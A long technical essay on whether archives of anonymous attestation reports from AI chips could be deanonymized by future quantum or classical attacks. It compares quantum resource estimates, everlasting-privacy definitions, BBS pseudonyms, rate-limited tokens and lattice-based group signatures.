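Some designs split the work into several runs. *Reducing the Number of Qubits in Quantum Discrete Logarithms on Elliptic Curves* (Chevignard, Fouque and Schrottenloher, 2026) describes one that needs 1,193 logical qubits and 22 runs of about 540 billion Toffoli gates each. (An earlier abstract swapped the figures for 224-bit and 256-bit curves, which may be why Babbush and colleagues quote 1,100.) At Google's gate speed, one run would take three months and all 22 nearly six years. The design set a record for using few qubits, but Google's 1,200-qubit circuit is almost as small and thousands of times faster.

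The newest design, from late November, is better suited to an attacker who can wait. *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (Guang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) uses 102 runs, each with 1,246 logical qubits and 11.9 million Toffoli gates, to recover the logarithm with a probability of at least 99%. At Google's gate speed, each run would take about three minutes and the whole computation about five hours. The total work is greater than in a single long run, but the machine only has to keep its quantum state intact for about three minutes at a time. Five hours is too long for intercepting a Bitcoin payment, but not for attacking a stored archive.

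Schneier on Security's *Breaking 256-bit Elliptic Curve Encryption with a Quantum Computer* (2022) reported researchers' estimate that breaking a 256-bit curve within an hour would take 317 million physical qubits. Google's 2026 estimate assumed the same physical error rate and reaction time, so the requirement fell more than 600-fold in four years through better algorithms and error correction alone.

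AI systems have begun to contribute to the design of attack circuits. Guang and colleagues report that submissions to ECDSA.Fail, a public leaderboard, cut the product of qubits and Toffoli gates for one point addition by 86%. Heffernan (2026), in *Quantum Computing in November 2026*, describes the project as a joint effort of researchers and AI agents. He also relays a report by Anthropic that its model Claude Mythos 5 worked for 53 hours with little human input and designed a point-addition circuit with 17 times fewer gates than the smallest previous design, but 12% more qubits. Heffernan's article promotes a vendor's post-quantum software. Point addition is only one component of an attack, but it accounts for most of the resources required.

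### The hardware that exists

*Quantum Horizon* (2026), a study of the threat to Bitcoin and Ethereum, estimates that the hardware of 2026 has roughly 1,000 to 1,200 physical qubits and that no one has demonstrated more than about a hundred logical qubits. Google's Willow processor has 105 physical qubits, about one five-thousandth of the number Google's design requires. IonQ says that no machine capable of its attack exists.

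Sceptics can argue that the estimates fell because the mathematics improved, while building a large machine that works remains an unsolved problem. Counting logical qubits also overstates progress, because those in the laboratory are much less reliable than an attack requires. Guang and colleagues count the chances for an error in a run by multiplying its logical qubits by its Toffoli gates. For the circuit of Häner and colleagues this gives 57 billion, and a single logical error can spoil the result, so the error rate per qubit and gate has to be well below one in 57 billion. In *Breakeven demonstration of quantum low-density parity-check codes* (Tham, Goldman and Debnath, 2026), a trapped-ion computer encoded 4 logical qubits in 18 physical ones. In some instances the logical qubits lasted about as long as the bare ions, or slightly longer. This is a real achievement, but the error rate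 is still far above what the attack requires.

The neutral-atom design has a similar gap. Researchers have trapped 6,100 atoms in one array, but they have run error-corrected operations on at most 500. Cain and colleagues assume a round of error checks takes one millisecond, but in recent work it took several. They also extrapolated the error rate of their codes, because the rates they need are too low to simulate directly.

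Other designs depend on parts that nobody has made. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) estimates that 22,593 cat qubits, a type of superconducting qubit, could break a 2048-bit RSA key in 3.14 days. Heffernan notes that this assumes each qubit goes about 100 years without a bit-flip error, while the longest such time measured with quantum control in peer-reviewed work is 22 seconds.

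Babbush and colleagues agree that scaling is the obstacle, but they expect progress in jumps, as each platform overcomes a particular barrier, and they caution against relying on small demonstrations for early warning. A laboratory that has solved its scaling problems might need little time to get from breaking a 32-bit curve to breaking a 256-bit one. This seems plausible, and it means that today's small machines are weak evidence about what will be possible in 2035. IonQ expects a 10,000-qubit machine in 2027 and one of roughly the necessary size around 2028, but a company's roadmap is also weak evidence.

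An archive makes the sceptics' position harder to rely on, because they have to be right for as long as anyone keeps a copy. The first attack may also go unnoticed. Babbush and colleagues suggest that the world might learn of an early machine from thefts on a blockchain, but someone who unmasks stored reports takes nothing that anyone would miss.

### Bitcoin's curve and pairing curves

The figures for secp256k1 don't carry over unchanged to group signatures, because secp256k1 has no usable pairing. Pairing-based schemes use other curves, such as Barreto–Naehrig curves or BLS12-381. Babbush and colleagues made no rigorous estimate for these, but they expect that breaking a 256-bit Barreto–Naehrig curve would take only moderately more resources than breaking secp256k1. BLS12-381 needs 381 bits for each coordinate of a point, which makes some of the quantum registers 50% larger. Even so, they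 expect the first quantum computers that can break secp256k1 to be able to break BLS12-381 too.

The gate count of Shor's algorithm gives a rough estimate of the extra time. It grows with the cube of the bit length, as *Performance Analysis of a Repetition Cat Code Architecture* (2023) notes. One factor comes from the length of the exponent and two from the arithmetic on coordinates. The exponents on BLS12-381 have 255 bits, about as many as on secp256k1, so only the arithmetic needs more gates, by a factor of $(381/256)^2$, or about 2.2. Google's 18 minutes would become 40, and IonQ's 25.7 days would become 57. The real factor could be higher, since the prime behind secp256k1 is close to a power of two, which simplifies the arithmetic.

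Much larger curves would not protect an archive either. Babbush and colleagues estimate that breaking a 1,024-bit curve would take almost five thousand logical qubits and 64 times the running time, or 19 hours per logarithm on Google's machine. That might be too slow for an attacker who needs a quick result, but not for one who has a copy of the reports and can wait.

### Machine time for the example archive

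The table converts the published estimates into time on one machine, for 256-bit curves without a pairing. It assumes that every attempt succeeds. The last two columns give the times for an archive of group signatures and for an archive of DAA or EPID reports.

| Machine | Physical qubits | One logarithm | Two logarithms | One million logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superconducting (Google) | under 500,000 | 18–23 minutes | 36–46 minutes | 34–44 years |
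| Neutral atoms, larger version | about 26,000 | 10 days | 20 days | 27,000 years |
| Trapped ions (IonQ) | 19,397 | 25.7 days | 51 days | 70,000 years |
| Neutral atoms, smaller version | 11,961 | 264 days | 1.4 years | 720,000 years |

Each attempt has a 63% chance of success, so IonQ's machine would need 51 days only if both first attempts worked, which has a probability of about 40%. The average is about 81 days. The attacker can check a candidate $x_1$ immediately by computing $u^{x_1}$ and comparing it with $h$. After both attempts succeed, opening the archive takes the four days of ordinary computing calculated earlier.

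Even the slowest machine in the table is therefore fast enough to open an archive of group signatures. Babbush and colleagues call this an on-setup attack, in which one quantum computation on fixed public values produces a secret that anyone can reuse on an ordinary computer. They describe such attacks as "especially insidious". For chip reports, the reusable secret is the opening key, and whoever finds it could sell it.

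The speed of the machine matters much more for DAA and EPID. Sorting the whole fleet is not feasible with a slow machine. A machine that works in minutes would need 34 years, but a rich attacker with 20 of them could finish in under two. Babbush and colleagues made a similar calculation for Ethereum, where about a million validators hold keys on BLS12-381. They found that 20 fast machines would need more than nine months to derive two thirds of the validators' keys, assuming the machines are as fast on that curve as on secp256k1.

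The validators' keys all have the same base, so a machine can do half the work for each key in advance. This also works for the entries in a DAA join record, since the issuer receives $P^f$ with the same $P$ from every chip, but not for reports that use a new random base each time. An attacker with the join-record entries for one company's 500 chips could compute the 500 logarithms in about three days on Google's machine, at nine minutes each, or in 35 years on IonQ's.

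### The classical route

A mathematical advance could open the archive without a quantum computer, and pairing-based cryptography has already suffered one that came close enough to matter. The cause is the pairing itself. Since $h = u^{x_1}$, any suitable point $w$ satisfies

$$e(h, w) = e(u, w)^{x_1}.$$

The values on both sides belong to an ordinary finite field. An attacker can therefore look for the same exponent $x_1$ in that field, where better algorithms exist than on the curve. For a 256-bit Barreto–Naehrig curve, the field's elements have 12 times as many bits, or 3,072. Designers had thought this large enough for 128-bit security, which means an attack would take about $2^{128}$ operations.

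In 2016 Taechan Kim and Razvan Barbulescu published an improved version of the number field sieve, the best known method for such fields. It exploits the fact that 12 is composite, which lets the attacker build the field in stages. Researchers later estimated the security of the curves at about 100 bits. By then, manufacturers had shipped chips that used these curves, including TPM 2.0 chips and Intel processors with EPID.

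At $10^{18}$ operations a second, about the speed of the largest supercomputers, $2^{128}$ operations would take 11 trillion years and $2^{100}$ would take 40,000 years. The 2016 result therefore didn't expose any archive. It did cut the security level by 28 bits, though, and another improvement of the same size would reduce 40,000 years to about 80 minutes. Nobody can say how likely that is. Designers have since moved to curves over larger fields, such as BLS12-381, but this protects only reports signed after the change.

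A classical attack would also weaken the protection that DAA and EPID get from requiring an attacker to compute a million logarithms. The number field sieve does most of its computation once for the whole field, and each further logarithm then takes much less. If all chips use the same curve, an attacker with enough computing power to find the logarithms for an opening key could probably find many more.

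### Migration dates

Governments and companies have set dates for replacing cryptography that a quantum computer would break. Google's target is 2029, which Babbush and Neven repeated when they presented the new estimates. NIST, the US standards agency, proposed in a November 2024 draft to disallow elliptic-curve signatures and key exchange after 2035, and to discourage the weaker variants after 2030. The US National Security Agency's timetable requires new equipment for national security systems to support quantum-resistant algorithms from January 2027, and the whole transition to be complete by 2035. Both government timetables predate the 2026 estimates. IonQ mentions a White House executive order on quantum security from the summer of 2026, which may have changed what federal agencies have to do.

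These dates say when organisations should stop using the old cryptography. They don't predict when an attack will become possible.

Organisations need to replace group signatures as early as they replace encryption, because a group signature has to keep its signer's identity confidential. IonQ argues that breaking secp256k1 is "an authentication problem, not a confidentiality problem", which post-quantum signatures can fix. This is right for Bitcoin, where a signature doesn't hide which key made it, but not for group signatures.

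## Anonymity against unlimited computing power

If an attestation report hid which chip produced it without relying on any hard mathematical problem, it would stay anonymous even after somebody built a quantum computer. Cryptographers call such protection everlasting. Most research on it comes from electronic voting, where officials publish encrypted ballots so that anyone can check the count. According to *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (2017), Tal Moran and Moni Naor worried that better technology might decrypt those ballots decades later, while they still carried voters' names. They defined a voting scheme as having everlasting privacy if its privacy doesn't depend on assumptions of cryptographic hardness. The correctness of the count may still depend on such assumptions, because an attacker would have to break them while the election was still running.

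### The attacker and the data

A definition also has to state which data the future attacker holds. Grontas, Pagourtzis and Zacharakis (2020), in *Security Models For Everlasting Privacy*, describe games with two attackers. One lives at the time of the election, has ordinary computers and may take part through corrupt voters. The other comes later and has unlimited computing power. The later attacker's data determine the grade of privacy:

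- **Weak everlasting privacy** protects against an attacker who has only the public record.
- **Everlasting privacy** protects against an attacker who also has everything the earlier attacker saw while taking part.
- **Strong everlasting privacy** protects against an attacker who has intercepted communications and insiders' data as well.

For AI chips, the archive of reports takes the place of the public record. The earlier attacker might own some of the chips or run a verifier. Insiders' data would include the join record and network logs.

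This setting requires changing the anonymity game for group signatures so that the advantage is negligible for every attacker, however long it computes, not only for those that run in polynomial time. An unlimited attacker can work out how likely each chip was to produce any given report, so the two chips' reports must have the same or almost the same probability distribution.

Post-quantum anonymity is weaker because it protects against attackers with quantum computers only if some other problem, usually one about lattices, stays infeasible for them. A mathematical advance could therefore still deanonymize an archive. *SoK* (Haines, Mosaheb and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 25 voting protocols, distinguishes everlasting privacy from post-quantum privacy and excludes protocols whose privacy is post-quantum but conditional. It also finds that most of the 25 aim only for "practical" everlasting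 privacy, which protects against an outsider who has all the public data but hasn't monitored the whole network. *Practical Everlasting Privacy* (Arapinis, Cortier and colleagues, 2013) suggests why, noting that perfect everlasting privacy may be difficult or even impossible to achieve in remote elections.

### Why a plain BBS proof is anonymous forever

The BBS credential scheme provides everlasting anonymity as long as its holder adds no pseudonym. Tessaro (2026), in *A Tale of BBS Credentials*, sets out how the holder randomises each proof. Up to a change of sign, it works as follows. The issuer has a secret $\gamma$ and encodes the chip's attributes, such as its model, in a value $C$. The chip's credential is a pair $(A, z)$ with $A^{\gamma+z} = C$. For each report, the chip picks a new random number $r$, other than zero, and computes

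$$\bar{A} = A^r, \qquad \bar{B} = (C A^{-z})^r.$$

Since $A^\gamma = C A^{-z}$, the second value equals $\bar{A}^\gamma$. The verifier can check this equality with a pairing and the issuer's public key, which proves that the credential is genuine without the chip ever sending $A$ itself.

$\bar{A}$ is equally likely to be any group element except 1, whichever chip made the report, and $\bar{B}$ is determined by $\bar{A}$ and the issuer's secret $\gamma$. Suppose the group consists of the 11 powers of 2 modulo 23, and $\gamma = 3$. One chip has $A = 13$, another has $A = 6$, and a stored report contains $\bar{A} = 16$ and $\bar{B} = 16^3 = 2$. An attacker who can compute any logarithm finds that the first chip would have needed $r = 10$, because $13^{10} = 16$, and the second $r = 9$, because $6^9 = 16$. Both values of $r$ were equally likely, so these two numbers don't help the attacker tell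 which chip made the report.

The report also contains a zero-knowledge proof that the chip knows the rest of its credential, with a challenge and randomised responses like those in the group signature of Boneh and colleagues. For any report and any chip with the same disclosed attributes, exactly one choice of random numbers would have produced that report. So even the issuer, who may know every chip's $A$ and $z$, can't recognise a chip's reports, and neither the join record nor a stolen credential helps an attacker do so.

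A quantum computer could still recover $\gamma$ and forge reports. Tessaro therefore describes BBS as not post-quantum secure, but adds that many protocols built on it have unconditional privacy. For an archive of old reports, lasting privacy matters more than protection against future forgery.

The guarantee depends on the chip's random numbers. If a chip expands one short secret seed into all its random numbers, an attacker with unlimited computing power can try every seed and see which one reproduces a report. Trying all 256-bit seeds is far beyond any known quantum attack, but anonymity then depends on the assumption that the generator is good. Everlasting anonymity needs a hardware noise source that supplies new randomness for every report, and owners would have to trust the manufacturer not to have planted a predictable one.

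The guarantee also covers only the cryptographic fields, so a network log can still reveal the sender. Grontas and colleagues suggest that an anonymous channel can help achieve the strong grade, but they ask whether this just replaces one problem with another, since the channel would have to work on a large scale without central control.

### The conflict with an opening key

A plain BBS proof has no opening authority. Adding one in the conventional way destroys the everlasting anonymity, whatever kind of cryptography the scheme uses. The argument has three premises:

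1. The public key fixes what the opening key does. Several opening keys may fit the same public key, but each of them opens an honest report to the right chip.
2. Opening needs only the report, the opening key and the join record.
3. The attacker has the report, the public key and the join record.

An attacker with unlimited computing power can try every possible opening key until one fits the public key, then open the report exactly as the authority would. The toy group signature shown earlier has 121 possible pairs of exponents, and only the authority's pair fits.

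Every opening key that fits the public key also opens reports correctly, because the set-up procedure could have produced any of these keys with that public key, and a correct scheme has to work in each case. This holds for both lattice-based encryption and discrete logarithms, so a post-quantum group signature with a conventional opening key has computational anonymity at best.

The argument applies a general fact about public-key encryption to Bellare and colleagues' definition of opening. Haines and colleagues point to the same weakness in the voting systems Helios and Belenios. Voters in these systems encrypt their ballots under the counting officials' public key, so secrecy depends on a hardness assumption. Any design that combines tracing with everlasting anonymity has to make one of the argument's premises false.

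Making the third premise false doesn't achieve much. If the issuer keeps the join record secret, the attacker can still open each report to a credential and sort the archive by chip, which is enough to win the anonymity game. Keeping the public key secret isn't practical because every verifier needs it. Withholding the reports would work, but only because the attacker would then have no archive.

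### Designs that avoid it

The simplest solution is to have no opening, as in a plain BBS proof. But then, if ten reports show forbidden firmware, the regulator can't find the chips responsible, or even tell whether one chip or ten sent them. A stolen key is a more serious problem because nobody can link its uses. Bernstein, Longley and colleagues warn in *Cryptographic Pseudonyms* that when credentials are fully unlinkable, a single failure of the locked-down hardware could allow unlimited fraudulent uses.

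Another way is to make the second premise false by requiring data that the report doesn't contain. Truderung (2025), in *Enhanced Anonymous Credentials for E-Voting Systems*, does this for ballots. A registrar turns each voter's identity $x$ into a commitment

$$\rho = g^x h^t,$$

where $t$ is random. The published ballot contains $\rho$. The voter's software sends $t$ separately to the voting server, which checks that $\rho$ belongs to the voter who has logged in, then discards $t$ without storing or logging it. For every possible voter, exactly one $t$ fits a given $\rho$. In the toy group with $g = 2$ and $h = 3$, the value 16 could be voter 5 with $t = 4$ or voter 7 with $t = 1$, since $2^5 \cdot 3^4$ and $2^7 \cdot 3^1$ both equal 16. Once the server has discarded the true $t$, an unlimited attacker can list all the candidates but can't choose among them.

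Truderung's commitment stays the same for each voter, so a chip that used the same one every day would make its reports linkable. An AI chip would need a new commitment in every report and a proof that the identity in it matches the chip's credential. The chip could send each report's $t$ to the opening authority, which might keep it for 90 days and then delete it. For the example fleet, that is 90 million values of 32 bytes, or 2.9 gigabytes. During those 90 days, the authority can open a report by dividing $\rho$ by $h^t$ and looking up the result in the join record. After the deletion, neither the authority nor a court can open the report, even if investigators discover a serious violation on day 91.

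The authority would also have to check each $t$ before the verifier accepted the report, because an offending chip could otherwise send a false value. The obvious check is to open the report, but then the authority would learn which chip made each report as it arrived. With a conventional key, the authority can open only suspicious reports.

A more serious objection, from Grontas and colleagues, is that if the chip sends $t$ over a network under ordinary encryption, the message is an encrypted identity like the one the design was supposed to remove. Anyone who recorded it could decrypt it later, so they conclude that such schemes reach the weak grade at most. Truderung's own trust assumptions include that the registrar, the server, the voter's software and a second device that checks the ballot do not keep or reveal $t$. Nobody can verify this from outside.

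A scheme can also reveal the chip's identity only when the chip exceeds a limit on the number of reports it may send. For example, suppose that a chip has the identity number 5, picks a secret slope of 2 for the day, and answers each verifier's challenge $c$ with $5 + 2c$ modulo 11. The answer 7 to the challenge 1 fits every possible identity, each with a different slope, so no amount of computing can recover the identity from that answer alone. If the chip sends a second report that day and answers 9 to the challenge 2, the two answers determine the line and hence the identity 5.

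This would suit a rule such as one report per chip per day, and it would catch an owner who copied a chip's key into several machines. But it would identify only chips that exceed the limit, whatever their reports contain. A chip that accurately reports forbidden firmware once a day would remain anonymous permanently. Since regulators would mostly want to trace chips because of what they report, they would lose a large part of their oversight.

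### Pseudonyms from N secrets

Pseudonyms let a verifier link a chip's reports within one context, a middle ground between full tracing and none. *BBS per Verifier Linkability* (Kalos and Bernstein, 2026) adds them to BBS credentials. It is a draft in the Crypto Forum Research Group, part of the research body that works alongside the IETF, the internet's standards organisation.

With a single secret $k$, a pseudonym is a base raised to the power $k$, as in DAA, and a quantum computer can link it to the chip's pseudonyms in other contexts. In the draft, a chip can have $N$ secrets instead, which it uses as the coefficients of a polynomial:

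$$p(z) = k_0 + k_1 z + \dots + k_{N-1} z^{N-1}, \qquad \text{pseudonym} = B^{p(z)}.$$

The chip computes the base $B$ and the number $z$ by hashing the name of the context, so every context has its own pair. The chip's proof shows that it used the secrets the issuer signed. The issuer signs these secrets without seeing them, because the chip sends only a hiding commitment when it joins. A DAA join record, by contrast, contains a value from which a quantum computer can calculate the chip's secret.

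In the version of 29 June 2026, Kalos and Bernstein give two slightly different limits on how many contexts a chip can use before a quantum computer can link its pseudonyms. They state that unlinkability holds if $N > M$, where $M$ is the number of pseudonyms that colluding verifiers have gathered, but in the next sentence they allow up to $N$ contexts. They leave the proof for a later version, but the correct bound can be derived in a few steps.

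An attacker with unlimited computing power can take the logarithm of each pseudonym to its base $B$, which gives $p(z)$ for that context. Pseudonyms from $M$ contexts give the attacker $M$ values of a polynomial with $N$ random coefficients.

- If $M \le N$, the values impose $M$ independent linear conditions on the $N$ coefficients. Every possible list of $M$ values therefore fits the same number of polynomials, $q^{N-M}$, where $q$ is the size of the group. All lists are equally likely, so pseudonyms from one chip look exactly like pseudonyms from $M$ different chips.
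- If $M = N + 1$, the attacker can calculate the polynomial from $N$ of the values and predict the remaining one. If the prediction is right, the pseudonyms came from one chip, apart from an accidental match with probability $1/q$.

A chip can therefore use $N$ contexts safely, so the condition $N > M$ can be relaxed to $N \geq M$. For example, take $N = 2$ and work modulo 11. A chip with $p(z) = 3 + 2z$ has the values 5 at $z = 1$ and 7 at $z = 2$. Any pair of values at these two points lies on some line, so the 5 and the 7 could equally well belong to different chips. But the line through them has the value 9 at $z = 3$, and if a pseudonym with that value appears at $z = 3$, the attacker can link all three.

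Going slightly over the limit doesn't unmask a whole fleet at once. An attacker who already knows $N$ of a chip's pseudonyms can recognise all the others. An attacker with only an unsorted archive would have to find which of a million pseudonyms per context lie on the same polynomial. This may be very hard, but relying on that difficulty would bring back a computational assumption.

As with DAA, anyone who extracts a chip's secrets can regenerate its old pseudonyms, whereas a plain BBS proof stays anonymous even then.

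### The cost for a chip

Each secret adds a 32-byte response to every proof. The rest of the proof and the pseudonym take about 300 bytes. The table shows how much data the secrets add for the example fleet over five years.

| Pseudonym changes | Secrets | Added to each report | Added to the archive | What any verifier can link immediately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 60 | 1.9 KB | 3.5 TB | a chip's reports within one month |
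| Weekly | 261 | 8.4 KB | 15 TB | a chip's reports within one week |
| Daily | 1,826 | 58 KB | 107 TB | nothing |
| Daily, with a new credential each month | 31 | 1.0 KB | 1.8 TB | nothing |

Monthly pseudonyms take little space, but they let the verifier group about 30 reports from each chip without breaking any cryptography. One such group may be enough to identify a chip if the attacker also knows when it was offline. Daily pseudonyms avoid this but take thirty times the space.

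The last row extrapolates from the draft, in which each new credential normally comes with new secrets. A chip that renewed its credential every month would need only enough secrets for the days of that month. But it would have to contact the issuer 60 times, and each credential would have to state its month so that a chip couldn't pose as two chips by using two credentials at once.

Computing time also grows with the number of secrets. In W3C's *[MINUTES] Data Integrity 2025-04-25* (2025), a record of a meeting at the web's standards body, Greg Bernstein reported that 100 secrets took less than a second and 1,000 took a couple of seconds. He thought 1,000 might strain a mobile phone. At that rate, 1,826 secrets would take roughly four seconds, which seems acceptable for one report a day, though the small security processor inside an AI chip may be slower than a phone.

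The limit of $N$ covers all verifiers together. If two inspectorates each use their own daily context names and later pool their archives, a chip needs 3,652 secrets. A hostile verifier could also use up the chip's secrets by inventing new names, so the chip has to count its contexts and refuse to go over $N$, even after a reset. Bernstein mentioned an alternative that needs no counting, but it is only computationally unlinkable.

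He also proposed using one secret by default, reasoning that nobody has a suitable quantum computer yet. This may be reasonable for a website login, but it would be a mistake for reports that verifiers may keep for decades, because a future quantum computer could link the pseudonyms of any chip that had used at least two contexts.

### A list in place of an opening key

Pseudonyms also make it possible to trace chips without a conventional opening key. Bernstein, Longley and colleagues imagine a buyer of controlled chemicals who uses a different pseudonym with each vendor. The vendors report all purchases to a monitor. The buyer gives its pseudonym secret only to the monitor, so the monitor can link the purchases but the vendors can't.

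An opening authority for chips could hold such a list, with the $N$ secrets of every chip. To trace a report, it would compute each chip's pseudonym for that day and look for a match. At the speed assumed earlier, this takes less than two minutes for the whole fleet, plus the time for some ordinary arithmetic to evaluate the polynomials. The first premise of the argument fails here because the public key doesn't determine the list. For up to $N$ contexts, an attacker with the archive and unlimited computing power learns nothing about who made which report, but the authority can trace every report. Combining $N$ secrets with a monitor is an extrapolation from the chemicals example.

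The authority gives up little oversight, but it has to guard a much larger secret than an opening key. For daily contexts, the list is 58 gigabytes, and a thief who copied it could open everything. The authority would also have to collect the chips' secrets in the factory or by some other route that nobody can record, because anyone who stored an encrypted transfer could decrypt it later.

Two bodies could share the risk by splitting each secret into two random numbers that sum to it. Each body would hold one number, which is useless without the other. The authority could also store the daily values of $p(z)$ instead of the coefficients, and delete each day's values when it no longer needed them. Because the values for $N$ days are independent, the remaining values would reveal nothing about the deleted ones.

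### Tokens that stay small

With the draft's method, daily pseudonyms require a lot of data because every report includes a response for every secret. *Everlasting Anonymous Rate-Limited Tokens* (Chairattana-Apirom, Döttling and colleagues, 2025) avoids a similar overhead. An issuer gives a user a "dispenser" that can produce up to $k$ tokens, which nobody can link to each other or to the issuing of the dispenser. Each token belongs to a context. If a user spends more than $N$ tokens in one context, the tokens reveal the user's identity.

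Earlier schemes of this kind from 2005 and 2006 had only computational anonymity. The 2025 construction is the first whose unlinkability holds against attackers with unlimited computing power. Its main advance is that the work of producing a token doesn't depend on $k$. An AI chip with $k = 1{,}826$ and $N = 1$ could make one token a day for five years, and each would take no more work than if $k$ were 60. If the chip's owner had copied its key, two machines using the same day's token would expose the chip.

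Some other parameters do grow with $k$, which Chairattana-Apirom and colleagues describe as unavoidable in their construction. A simple count suggests why. To produce 1,826 repeatable 32-byte identifiers that look independent even to an attacker with unlimited computing power, a chip must store at least 58 KB of random secrets. An AI chip can easily store that much, and the main problem was sending 58 KB with every report.

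Unforgeability in this scheme still depends on pairings, so a quantum computer could forge tokens. Chairattana-Apirom and colleagues wanted to protect the anonymity of stored tokens against future quantum attacks. They chose to give up post-quantum security for every property that doesn't concern privacy because they judged that a construction from lattices or similar assumptions would be "rather inefficient".

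This tradeoff is sensible for old reports but less attractive for a chip that must keep reporting once forgery becomes possible. The scheme also allows only the limited tracing described earlier, so a regulator who wants to identify the chip behind a single alarming report would need another method.

Lattice-based tokens have since become an alternative. Youdom Kemmoe, Lysyanskaya and Nguyen presented what they call the first such construction in *Lattice-Based Rate-Limited Tokens in the Random Oracle Model* (August 2026). The tokens come from a pseudorandom function, which stretches a short secret into many values that only look random. A short secret can't hold enough randomness to make many tokens truly independent, so an attacker with unlimited computing power could link them. The scheme is meant to resist forgery by quantum computers as well as unmasking, but both protections last only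 as long as the lattice problems stay hard to solve.

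## Lattice-based and hash-based replacements

A fleet with a conventional opening key can have only computational anonymity, so its designers must choose which mathematical problem that anonymity depends on. The main candidates to replace discrete logarithms are problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Nobody knows a fast quantum algorithm for these problems. Another family of signature schemes uses only ciphers and hash functions. Both kinds of signature are much larger than the 192-byte signatures in Boneh and colleagues' 2004 scheme.

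### Two lattice problems

Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Traceable Signatures from Lattices*, give the standard definitions. In learning with errors (LWE), somebody picks a secret vector $s$ of whole numbers modulo $q$. Each sample consists of a random vector $a$ and the number

$$b = a \cdot s + e \pmod q,$$

where $e$ is a small random error. The problem is to tell a collection of such samples from pairs in which $b$ is random too. With $q = 23$ and the secret $s = (3, 7)$, three samples might look like this:

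| $a$ | $a \cdot s$ modulo 23 | Error $e$ | $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 9) | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| (10, 2) | 21 | −1 | 20 |
| (6, 15) | 8 | 0 | 8 |

An attacker sees only the first and last columns. Without the errors, solving the first two rows would give $s = (3, 7)$. With the errors, the same calculation gives $(11, 1)$. In this toy version, the attacker can still try all 529 possible secrets and keep those that come within 1 of every $b$. A lattice group signature has thousands of unknowns instead of two, so there are too many possible secrets to try.

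In the short integer solution problem (SIS), the attacker receives a random matrix $A$ and has to find a vector $z$ of small whole numbers, not all zero, with $Az = 0$ modulo $q$. A single equation is easy to solve. For example, if its coefficients are 4, 9 and 10 modulo 23, then $z = (1, 1, 1)$ works because $4 + 9 + 10 = 23$. With many equations, elimination still finds solutions quickly, but they contain large numbers, and finding a solution with only small numbers becomes infeasible.

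Practical schemes use "module" versions of both problems, in which polynomials take the place of single numbers. This makes keys and signatures smaller, but attackers could exploit the extra structure.

### A group signature in three steps

*Shorter Lattice-Based Group Signatures via “Almost Free” Encryption and Other Optimizations* (Lyubashevsky, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) describes a scheme with the usual structure of a certificate, an encrypted identity and a zero-knowledge proof.

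**The issuer certifies the chip's number.** It publishes two matrices, $A$ and $B = AR$, and a vector $u$, and keeps $R$, whose entries are small, to itself. A chip with the member number $m$ receives a short vector $s$ that satisfies

$$[A \mid B + mG]\, s = u,$$

where $G$ is a fixed public matrix. Anyone can check such a vector, but finding a short one for a new $m$ without knowing $R$ is a problem much like SIS.

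**The chip encrypts its number to the opening authority.** The authority's public key consists of LWE samples, written as a matrix $A_0$ and a vector $b_1 = s_1 A_0 + e_1$, where $s_1$ is the opening key. The chip picks a short random vector $r$ and computes

$$t_0 = A_0\, r, \qquad t_1 = b_1 \cdot r + m.$$

When the authority subtracts $s_1 \cdot t_0$ from $t_1$, it gets $m$ plus a small error.

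The three samples in the table can serve as a toy public key. Suppose the chip has $m = 11$ and picks $r = (1, 0, 1)$, so it adds the first and third samples. Modulo 23, this gives $t_0 = (10, 1)$ and $t_1 = 7 + 8 + 11 = 3$. The authority knows the secret $(3, 7)$, so it computes $3 \cdot 10 + 7 \cdot 1 = 14$ and subtracts this from $t_1$ to get $3 - 14 = 12$, which is one more than the correct value of 11.

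If the authority's decryption is off by one, it could accuse the wrong chip. Lyubashevsky and colleagues prevent this by having the chip also encrypt its number multiplied by $\sqrt{q}$. Suppose $q$ is 10,000 and the chip's number is 4321. The second ciphertext then encrypts 432,100, which is 2100 modulo 10,000. The authority might decrypt the first ciphertext as 4323, with an error of 2, and the second as 2097, with an error of −3. It multiplies the first result by 100 and subtracts it from the second, which leaves −203 modulo 10,000. Since $-203 = -3 - 100 \cdot 2$, the authority can recover both errors and correct 4323 to 4321.

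**The chip proves that it did both steps correctly.** If the matrix in the certificate equation were public, the chip could pick a random masking vector $y$, compute $w = [A \mid B + mG]\, y$, hash $w$ and the message to get a challenge $c$, and answer with $z = cs + y$. The verifier would check that $z$ is short and that $[A \mid B + mG]\, z = w + cu$.

The answer must not reveal $s$. Suppose $cs$ adds either 1 or −1 to some entry of $z$, and the chip picks that entry of $y$ between −10 and 10. An answer of 11 would reveal that $cs$ added 1. The chip therefore discards any answer outside the range −9 to 9 and starts again. Within that range, every answer is equally likely whether $cs$ added 1 or −1.

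But the matrix contains $m$, which the verifier must not learn. So the chip commits to $m$ and $w$, which fixes their values without revealing them, and proves that the committed values satisfy the equation. The commitment has the same form as the encryption, and Lyubashevsky and colleagues use one object for both. This saves a lot of space because the report includes $t_0$ only once, and $t_0$ can be 20 to 30 times as large as $t_1$.

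### Which assumption protects old reports

Anonymity depends on the hardness of LWE. An attacker who solves the LWE instance in the authority's public key gets $s_1$ and can open every report in the archive. The opening key is therefore a single point of failure, as it was in the pairing-based scheme, where computing two discrete logarithms was enough to recover it.

SIS and related problems prevent an attacker from forging certificates or changing committed values. Lyubashevsky and colleagues also need LWE in their proof against forging, to show that $AR$ looks like a random matrix. But someone who learned only to forge certificates in 2040 would know nothing new about a report from 2027.

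Chen, Hough and El Kassem, in *Collaborative, Segregated NIZK (CoSNIZK) and More Efficient Lattice-Based Direct Anonymous Attestation*, use a recent assumption called ISIS<sub>f</sub>. Under this assumption, an attacker who can request many credentials from the issuer still cannot produce a new one. Jeudy and Sanders (2026), in *Compact Lattice Anonymous Credentials from Tighter Approximate Range Proofs*, call such assumptions "ad-hoc" and "exotic". They report that credentials based on standard assumptions still perform worse, though their own techniques narrow the gap.

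Whether a new assumption is acceptable for archived anonymity depends on what it protects. If ISIS<sub>f</sub> fails, the issuer has to replace its credentials and verifiers have to stop accepting the old ones, but the stored reports stay anonymous as long as LWE holds. A new assumption behind the encryption would be much riskier, because nobody can re-encrypt the archived copies.

### Sizes since 2010

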